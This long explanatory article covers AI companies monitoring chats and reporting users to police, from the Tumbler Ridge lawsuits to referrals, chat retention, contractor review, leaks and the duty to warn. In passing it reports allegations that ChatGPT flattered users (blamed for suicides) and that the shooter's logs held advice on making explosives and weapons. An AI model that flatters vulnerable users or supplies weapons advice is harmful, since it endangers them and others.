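In September, OpenAI's lawyers argued as their first defence that the cases belong in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). The choice of court could affect how much the families receive because, as the Canadian lawyer Lee points out, British Columbia's law sharply limits what relatives can recover when a child is killed. She adds that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has this kind of duty to warn.

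In a further motion, which became public in less redacted form on 7 December, OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI's voluntary rule now goes further than that duty, since the company can call the police even if the user has not identified a target. The company made a similar argument over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and also said it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because staff read the conversations, closed the account over them and discussed calling the police.

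OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they help less with the claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody, because each refusal means ChatGPT had classified a request as unsafe.

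The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. In the motion, OpenAI replies that after a run of "safe completions", answers limited to what the model treats as safe, she complained about the new version and said she would switch to another company's AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so this must have happened on her second. ChatGPT was giving guarded answers to a user OpenAI had already banned for violence, and the company did not know who she was.

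As of early December 2026, the court had not ruled on where the cases belong or on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

### Would a report have prevented the attack?

Eby has said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. A report in June 2025 would have reached a police force that knew the household. Officers had gone to the home several times in previous years over concerns about Van Rootselaar's mental health, and had more than once detained her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had also seized guns there about two years earlier, but the legal owner successfully petitioned to get them back.

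This history supports reporting early. OpenAI's staff had to judge whether a threat was credible from the conversations, without knowing about the detentions or the guns. The police knew about both, but not about the conversations. There was further evidence on Roblox, a gaming platform, where Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall. A call from OpenAI would have let the police consider the conversations alongside what they already knew. On its own, however, this reasoning would justify reporting nearly everyone who writes about violence, because the police know things that OpenAI doesn't about many of its users.

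The police could have acted on a report even if she had committed no crime. Section 117.04 of Canada's Criminal Code lets them seize a person's guns if there are reasonable grounds to believe that possessing them endangers that person or someone else. They normally need a warrant, unless the danger makes it impracticable to get one. A judge then reviews the evidence and can ban the person from having guns for up to five years. Under a 2023 law, anyone, including a relative, can ask a court for an emergency ban of up to 30 days. Officers might also have taken her to hospital again, if she had met the legal conditions at the time.

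It is less clear that police would have found the guns she used. Before the attack, the RCMP had never seized the main weapon she used at the school or the shotgun she used at the home, and days afterward they still did not know where the main weapon came from, according to Castanet's *Police don't know origin of main gun used in Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Ordinary rifles and shotguns do not have to be registered in Canada, so police records would not have listed every gun in the house. The earlier seizure had not kept guns out of the home either. A retired RCMP officer said in CKPG Today's *A warning unheeded* (2026) that guns may have been wrongly returned because of mistakes over seizures and court deadlines.

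For a report to prevent the attack, the police would have had to take it seriously, have legal grounds to act, and separate her from the guns, and she would have had to remain without guns or the wish to use them for eight months. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance of success given the ones before, a report would have had about a 24% chance of preventing the attack. The 70% is only an illustration, and the police might also have helped in other ways, for example by prompting her family to get her treatment. It is fair to say that a report might well have prevented the attack, but too strong to say that it would have. Even a one-in-four chance of saving eight people would be an excellent reason to call the police.

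The staff who had to decide in June 2025 could not know that those eight people were in danger. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more predictable, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Anyone who reads Van Rootselaar's messages now is in the same position, including judges, jurors and OpenAI's managers when they say they would refer the account today.

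It would be fairer to consider every account that looked like hers in June 2025. If one in 1,000 of those users would otherwise attack somebody, and a report had a 24% chance of stopping the attack, OpenAI would have to report about 4,200 users to prevent one attack. That may well be worthwhile if an officer checks each name against existing files and closes the case when nothing turns up, but probably not if armed officers go to every door. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many accounts it closes for violence, how many it reports and what the police found. O'Leary promises in the letter to keep working on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but does not promise any figures.

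British Columbia's chief coroner has called an inquest that will examine gun oversight and how online platforms share information with the police (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). The inquest cannot start until the police investigation ends. It may establish whether the RCMP would have acted on a report, which is not yet known.

OpenAI's failure to notice Van Rootselaar's second account is easier to judge, because doing so doesn't require guessing what she would do. The company's systems detected only her first account, although The Next Web writes that "the detection worked". When OpenAI closed that account, she learned that the company had noticed her, but it told nobody who could have helped or stopped her. When OpenAI bans someone for violence and decides not to tell the police, it should at least be able to recognise when that person returns and review the case again. That would require closer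 monitoring only of the small group of people whom reviewers have already found to be breaking the rules.

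## Users reported to the police who said they were joking or keeping a diary

Critics of OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge wanted it to report users to the police more often. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, each reported many users to the police. Some of these users later said they had been joking, and one said she used Claude as a diary. The police had to decide how seriously to take words that users had typed only to a chatbot.

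### Threats against Anthropic

One Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday that he intended to kill its employees, as Brinsa recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report and phoned the man, who said he had been joking. By 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

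An Anthropic spokesperson told the Standard that the company's safeguards process had worked as intended. But a delay of more than three and a half days is too long if someone with a rifle is about to use it. Anthropic's policy on government requests allows it to volunteer information in an emergency "that may result in imminent physical harm or death", according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). Its privacy policy is broader. The passage quoted in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) covers serious harm to people or property and doesn't mention imminence.

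The August report fits the broader policy better. The employee who spoke to the police said he was not worried for his safety but that the company wanted the incident documented, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). The report was one of at least nine that Anthropic made to the San Francisco police that year about threats to its staff and offices. Five of those reports were about messages that users had typed to Claude or to Anthropic's customer support, and in all five the company gave the police identifying details, such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses.

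On 29 July a user wrote that they were taking 20 pounds of plastic explosive to the San Francisco office that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. Anthropic reported the message to the police the next day, but its analyst told them he did not find the threat credible. In June an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and could not reach a human wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence, and judged the threat credible. The man later told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" and that he still uses Claude.

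Anthropic therefore seems to have let a man keep his account after an employee judged his threat credible, but it banned the AR-15 user, who worried its staff less. Anthropic hasn't published a rule that explains both decisions.

In all these cases Anthropic was the target of the threat and also decided whether to call the police. It has reason to be careful, since days after the August messages security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But a needless report does Anthropic very little harm, while it puts the user's name in a police file. The user may also stay in the company's own files, since Anthropic has said it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", according to The American Prospect. Someone outside the security department should check that Anthropic reports threats against itself by the same standard as threats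 against anyone else.

On 24 November a South Korean man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic immediately told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, and they traced him through his IP address. On 2 December officers searched his apartment for explosives while a tactical unit stood by (Moon, 2026, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*). They found nothing and ended the investigation at the scene. The man said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke. Police took eight days to reach him, which would have been far too long if he had had a bomb. He also lived an ocean away from the building he threatened.

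Police can also go to the wrong person's home. Futurism raised the possibility of "swatting", in which someone impersonates a victim and makes violent threats so that armed officers are sent to the victim's home. Human review offers little protection against this, because a reviewer can see the account and its messages but not who typed them.

### The Florida diary and the law on threats

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About 20 hours later she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages because of their severity, and the company reported her after its reviewers read them. Deputies from the same sheriff's office arrested her at home without incident. Constantin reports that court records list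 a felony charge filed on 30 September. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Anthropic did not comment publicly on the case.

According to the sheriff, one user said she uses AI like a diary. This differs from saying it was a joke, because someone may mean a threat they write in a diary but expect nobody to read it. The police can't learn much from either explanation alone, because someone who planned to carry out the threat would have good reason to give the same one.

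Threats are crimes largely because they frighten the people who receive them. In a case described in the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Virginia Woman Arrested for Making Threats to Florida Officials* (2026), a state representative, a sheriff's employee and a judge received threatening letters. Such letters can terrify the people who open them even if the writer never intends to carry out the threats. A threat typed to Claude frightens nobody until the company passes it on. It matters mainly as evidence of what the writer may do, so whether she meant it is much more important than it would be with a letter.

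Florida's statute on written threats, section 836.10, prohibits sending, posting or transmitting a threat to kill or injure someone, or to commit a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The threat does not have to reach its target. Saying it was a joke does not necessarily prevent a charge. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *East Lake High School Student Arrested for Written Threats* (2025) describes a 15-year-old who wrote in a group chat that everyone was getting shot. She said she was joking because she was angry that she couldn't leave school early. Detectives still charged her. However, she had sent the message to other people, and they could have believed it.

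In the Bonita Springs case, prosecutors can argue that Anthropic's staff could view the messages and did. The defence can reply that the defendant was writing to a program, and that a company's ability to view a private note does not make it a message to another person. I think the defence has the better argument only if the court worries about the consequences of accepting the prosecution's argument.

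 If access by a company's staff is enough, a threat in an unsent email draft or an online notebook could be a felony too.

The First Amendment also requires prosecutors to prove something about the speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that they must show, at a minimum, that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the words as threatening violence. Someone who believed that no person would read her messages had little reason to consider how a reader would take them. Prosecutors could point to Anthropic's privacy policy, but many users never read such policies. Her wording may hurt her more, since "last chance" sounds like something one says to somebody, though she may have been saying it to Claude.

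Moon reports that South Korean police are considering whether the man in Namyangju can be charged at all, since he made his threats in a conversation with a chatbot and did not post them publicly.

Even if the Florida charge fails, Anthropic may have been right to report her. To report a user, a company needs only a good reason to think someone is in danger, while a conviction requires proof of a crime. Florida also allows the police to ask a court to remove a dangerous person's guns for up to a year without a conviction. When someone writes at five in the morning that she is about to shoot people, such an order may protect the public better than a felony charge for what she wrote.

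### The Brazilian farmer

The case for a referral was stronger in Brazil, where the possible victim was a child. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo asked ChatGPT about the effects of toxic substances and wrote that he had offered a man 50,000 to kill him and his son. He wrote that the man had refused because the victim was a child. OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities, and the case reached the state police on 16 June. The police believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June and arrested him on 19 June, according to the BBC News Brasil report *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026).

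In another message he said he wanted to know where his urge to kill people came from. People say such things to therapists because they want help, and that message alone would be a poor reason to arrest anyone. But the message about the money described something he had supposedly already done, which the police could check. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that they seized his phone to find out whether he had hired anyone. He admitted having the conversations but denied meaning to kill his son.

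Police arrested a Brazilian farmer after he told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his son. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a later BBC account, reports that officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose at his home. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said that everything the platform had reported proved true, but these items don't establish that. The noose suggests that the farmer was at risk of suicide, and the bottles prove little until a laboratory identifies their contents. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

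On 13 August, after 54 days, a court released him because the police had not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. But it ordered him to wear an electronic tag and to stay away from his son and the boy's mother. He still faced no charges in late September.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). If so, investigators could not tell whether he was answering a leading question, continuing a story or ignoring advice to get help. A message such as "yes, on Saturday" can't be understood without the question before it. OpenAI also has its own interest in the replies, since they would show whether ChatGPT had encouraged him.

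Anthropic gave the San Francisco police even less about the AR-15 user. It refused to show them his messages, citing an internal policy, according to The American Prospect. Withholding messages keeps a user's unrelated disclosures private, but it also makes the police depend on the company's description of a threat. It would be fairer to send only the exchange around each alarming message, including the AI's replies. The user's lawyer should get the same text.

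### More than 200 referrals and no outcomes

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about the farmer, who had not been charged as of the last press reports about him. The other was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Stalking involves conduct towards a victim, so such a case does not have to depend on what the user told a chatbot.

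OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users and referred roughly one in 4.5 million of them over the quarter. A rate this low suggests that reviewers are selective, but it doesn't show that they select the right people, and the same number of referrals could prevent very few attacks or many. Suppose a referral has a one-in-four chance of stopping a user who would otherwise attack somebody. Then 200 referrals a quarter would prevent about one attack every five years if one referred user in 1,000 is such a person, or about ten a year if one in 20 is.

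Rijo points out that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, give arrests or charges, or compare the total with earlier quarters. To judge accuracy, outsiders would need at least these numbers:

- how many conversations the software flagged for possible violence, and how many of those the reviewers dismissed;
- how many referrals concerned a named person, a wider plot or a threat against OpenAI itself;
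- how often the police found a weapon, a plan or an intended victim, and how often they found nothing;
- how many users the police detained, and how many they released without charge;
- how many users OpenAI reviewed but did not refer who went on to hurt somebody;
- how long it took from the message to human review, and from review to the report.

Arrests alone would be a poor measure of danger. Police in Florida can arrest someone for the words themselves, so an arrest may confirm only that the user typed what the company reported. What the police found afterwards is better evidence. OpenAI may not always learn what they found, but with about 200 cases a quarter it could ask about every one.

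OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence and other dangers. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing any of the numbers above. Readers will learn little about how often the company is wrong from examples it picks itself.

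Outsiders know about Anthropic's nine San Francisco reports because the Standard reviewed police records. Those records cover one city and only threats against the company, so they leave out the woman in Florida.

### What the companies' policies leave out

*AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what chatbot developers Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public, including on their websites. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. Such a study can compare the companies' promises, but it can't establish whether reviewers keep them.

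Writing about the paper, Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies list what the company may do but don't explain who decides, how fast or at what threshold. If a woman who uses Claude as a diary reads only that Anthropic "may" share data, she can't tell whether an angry sentence will lead deputies to visit her. Anthropic could publish invented examples of messages it would and would not report, which would help users without giving a dangerous person much to exploit.

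Publishing a threshold would matter less for Meta's Llama models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer, where Meta receives no conversation to flag. With Claude, Anthropic's software can flag a conversation and its staff can read it. Brinsa notes that the company's policies also don't explain what happens to conversations its reviewers decide not to report.

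## What happens to stored conversations: courts, contractors and leaks

When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the conversation usually stays on the company's servers with everything else the user has written. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Old conversations help monitoring, but opposing lawyers, contractors and hackers can also access them for reasons unrelated to safety.

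### Deleted chats and The New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles without permission to build AI. It suspected that some people used ChatGPT to get around its paywall and then deleted the chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this harmed users' privacy, but in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, kept the order in force, as Law360 reported.

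If someone wrote about an affair that summer and then deleted the chat, OpenAI therefore kept a copy in its legal archive. The duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved.

The newspapers also wanted to read chats, and first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The dispute narrowed to 20 million, which OpenAI picked at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024. That range excludes every chat written while the preservation order was in force.

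OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that might contain Times articles. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the newspapers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. But chats without copied articles are also relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use, because they show what people mostly use ChatGPT for. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld her orders, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

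Wang relied partly on OpenAI's removal of identifying details, which offers limited protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. A long conversation about a marriage can reveal much more than a list of searches, so limits on who may read the logs are a more important safeguard than removing those details. OpenAI said that only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access, and that they could not publish what they read.

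In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search them. Deleting old chats protects users, but once a lawsuit begins the other side can call it destroying evidence. A company that never stored the chats would avoid both the risk to users and the accusation.

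### The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge logs

Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs are central to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the court to keep them secret, but on 3 December 2026 Judge Corley refused and ordered their release on 8 December with narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

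American courts presume that the public may see court records, so OpenAI needed specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She found a "blanket" request especially inappropriate when the press had already published much of the material.

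The plaintiffs wanted two redactions. Corley agreed to withhold advice on making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing it. She refused to withhold possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT replied to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

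Van Rootselaar is dead and cannot object, and the logs may mention relatives and classmates who were never consulted. Only OpenAI argued for full secrecy, but the logs might embarrass the company, and it also relies on them in its own defence. Corley was right to be sceptical, but a court weighing a user's privacy would do better to hear from someone who represents only the user.

### Requests from governments and private litigants

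Governments can also demand chats. The table shows how many requests OpenAI received in three half-year periods, according to its reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content: name, email address, payments | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content: the text and files themselves | 13 | 75 | 146 |
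| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. It has not published that breakdown for 2026. The table leaves out American national security requests, which the law lets OpenAI report only in wide ranges (0 to 249 for late 2025).

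These numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size. Governments asked for chat content about 73 times a quarter in early 2026, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative the next quarter. A user worried about the police reading a chat therefore has at least as much reason to consider OpenAI's own monitoring as search warrants.

Private litigants, such as a spouse in a custody case or a former employer, can also serve subpoenas. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing anything "where legally possible and appropriate", and it may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the user. But in many lawsuits the user has to hand over relevant chats anyway.

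The Stored Communications Act would protect chats more strongly because it has no exception for civil subpoenas. If it covered ChatGPT, OpenAI would generally have to withhold chats from private litigants unless the user agreed. Corley found only that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies, so another court could decide that it does.

### Contractors who read real chats

OpenAI also pays people to read chats that neither a court has requested nor software has flagged. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

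The contractors do not see usernames, and software called Privacy Filter removes personal information before they read the conversations. OpenAI admits that sensitive details can still get through, and says on its Privacy Filter page that the software can miss uncommon identifiers. For example, "my brother, the only vet on the island" would identify him to any islander without giving a name or address. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live.

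Part of this work is meant to make ChatGPT safer. The documents show contractors training it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. Plaintiffs have blamed an earlier model's flattery for several suicides. But a contractor on Project Lily may read about a user's illness or divorce only because the chat was in the sample, whereas a safety investigator opens a chat because something in it looks dangerous. The contractor's reading is harder to justify without the user's clear agreement. Users can opt out of training, but the setting is easy to miss, as the woman with the seaside photograph found.

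Other companies also have people review chats. Anthropic told Cox's publication, 404 Media, that it uses human review for users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes contractors who saw users' real names and other personal details. Anthropic's approach is easier to defend because users have to switch the setting on before a contractor can read their chats.

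When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human readers, the company did not answer, and after publication it pointed to a help page. Inadequate disclosure could be a legal problem in Europe. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a banking authority that had sent comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court held that an organisation must tell people who will receive their data when it collects the data, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have to tell users about its contractors even if it removed names from the conversations.

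The ruling settled when the duty applies, but not whether a help page is enough to meet it. Constantin writes that the ruling settled the part that matters, but the second question matters too. A sentence on the screen where people type would be much clearer than a help page. OpenAI could add one at almost no cost, though some users would trust the company less.

### Leaks from companion apps

Leaks expose intimate chats to people who have no duties to the user. In October 2025 the security news site Cybernews reported that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who found its address. The server exposed more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 users. Much of the material was sexual. The data contained no names or email addresses, but someone could match its IP addresses and device identifiers with other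 leaked data.

In 2024, a hacker breached Muah.AI, a site for creating AI girlfriends, and took about 1.9 million email addresses along with the prompts that users had written, according to the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned. Many prompts were explicit, and some described the sexual abuse of children. Many people use their own name in their email address, so a blackmailer could easily identify them.

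Any company that keeps intimate chats to check them later risks a similar leak, although neither of these leaks came from safety monitoring. A small companion app may have nobody whose main job is security, so a rule that makes every chatbot company store more text for safety could do the most harm at the companies least able to protect that text. Companies could reduce the risk by deleting unflagged chats quickly and keeping flagged ones separately, under tighter access.

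### Altman's case for an "AI privilege"

A privilege is a legal right to keep certain communications out of court. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to save deleted chats, Altman wrote on X that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and called for "something like 'AI privilege'". The next month, he said on Theo Von's podcast that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. He said a court could make OpenAI produce what they told it, although a therapist could usually keep the same words private. Axios (2025) also noted that chats lack the legal confidentiality of a consultation with a doctor or lawyer.

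Altman is right that the difference is hard to defend from the user's side. Someone who can't afford a therapist gets less protection for the same confession. But therapists and lawyers can lose their licence if they breach their professional duties. OpenAI wants users to have a similar privilege without being under similar duties itself. A privilege could also hide evidence of what a chatbot did. If one had covered Van Rootselaar's chats, the families might have found it very hard to show what ChatGPT told her. Any privilege should therefore have an exception for claims against the company.

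The privilege would also have to exclude most of what people do with ChatGPT. Courts would have to decide message by message which parts of a chat were like therapy and which were something else, such as a request for a pasta recipe or a plan for fraud. And because a privilege applies only in legal proceedings, it would not keep out Project Lily's contractors or the hacker who broke into Muah.AI.

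American courts have ruled on some related questions, mostly about legal work. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a man charged with fraud had used Claude to work on his defence and wanted to keep the documents from prosecutors. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February that lawyer-client privilege did not cover them. Claude is not a lawyer, and the man could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. The rule protecting trial preparation did not apply either, because he had not acted on his lawyers' instructions. Rakoff left open whether the result might differ if they had told him to use Claude.

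The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself in an employment case. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not amount to showing her work to her opponent. Neither case was about intimate use, but Rakoff's reasoning would be a serious obstacle for anyone claiming a therapy-like privilege, because companies that monitor chats reserve the right to disclose them.

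The Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), partly because courts would lose little evidence, since patients who feared disclosure would not speak freely anyway. Chatbot users already speak freely without a privilege, so an AI privilege would deprive courts of a good deal of existing evidence. That loss could shrink if users came to expect somebody to read their chats and said less as a result.

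### Does fear of being read change what people write?

In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He took the subjects from a list of terms the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before the news, but they fell to about 2.2 million within two months and then trended downward. Penney found no similar change in his comparison groups of articles.

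The timing supports his explanation, but some of the drop may have been readers losing interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing, which happened only two months before the disclosures. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 other countries over the same period. Searches fell most for terms that people rated as sensitive both personally and with regard to the government. This suggests that the effect extends beyond terrorism-related topics, though searching is different from confiding in an AI.

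An experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, *It's only a computer* (2014), comes closer to intimate use. They had 239 people do a health interview with an animated character on a screen, and told some that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosure and showed sadness more openly, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. This suggests that human review may discourage confiding more than automatic detection does. But the imagined person in the experiment was listening live, whereas a reviewer reads a chat later, if at all, and users easily forget that this may happen.

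Researchers could test this directly by telling half of a group of volunteers that staff may read their chats and the other half that only software will, then comparing what they write. OpenAI could also apply Penney's method to its own records, checking whether the share of users who talk about suicide fell after August 2025, when it disclosed that it reports some users to the police, or after the stories about Project Lily. Changes to the models and to OpenAI's counting methods would complicate the comparison. Even a small effect would matter. Penney measured a drop of about 27%, and if talk of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT fell by only a tenth as much, some 36,000 people a week would stop mentioning it.

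## When therapists may break confidentiality

Therapists depend on patients speaking freely, and the law protects what patients tell them far better than what people type to a chatbot. But in much of the United States, a therapist who learns that a patient may kill somebody must act on it. Judges and therapists have argued for half a century about whether this rule saves lives or keeps dangerous people away from treatment.

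### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then ordered the staff to destroy Moore's notes and to make no further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

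*Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) gives these facts as her parents alleged them, because the Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether they could sue. The court held that they could. Under its ruling, a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether Moore and his colleagues had been negligent.

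People ordinarily have no legal duty to control another person or to warn of what that person may do. The court relied on an exception for people in a "special relationship" with either the dangerous person or the victim, and held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. It compared the therapist to a doctor who must warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. The court held that the campus police had no duty to warn because they had no such relationship with Poddar, even though they had detained him.

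The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority answered that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that hindsight alone cannot prove negligence. It called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". But it wrote that therapists should protect the patient's privacy as far as safety allows and should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them.

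Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore had actually predicted the killing. He thought that holding therapists liable for dangers they "should have" predicted would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice William Clark, who dissented, expected therapists who feared lawsuits to warn others or commit the patient whenever in doubt. Some patients would then avoid treatment, others would hide their violent thoughts, and those reported by their therapists would lose the trust that makes therapy work. Since many more patients make threats than carry them out, he predicted "a net increase in violence". He also cited an estimate that hospitals confined as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would become violent, a precision of about 5%.

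Poddar's case gives Clark some support. Poddar broke off contact with Moore about two months before the killing, around the time the police detained him. The attempt to confine him may have ended his therapy and did nothing to protect Tarasoff, whereas a phone call to her parents might have helped.

### How states changed the duty

California soon narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood and did so within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. In 1985 the legislature came close to what Justice Mosk had wanted, limiting therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

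Other states adopted different rules. In *The Tarasoff Rule*, Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014) count 33 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 11 that let therapists warn without requiring it, and six that give no guidance. An earlier review they cite found only 27 states with a duty, so even legal researchers had trouble agreeing on what the law was. In a survey of psychologists that Johnson and colleagues describe, 76% chose the wrong description of their own state's law. Many thought it required more than it did, and 41% wrongly believed they should warn the victim and the police even when the patient seemed unlikely to act or the risk was uncertain.

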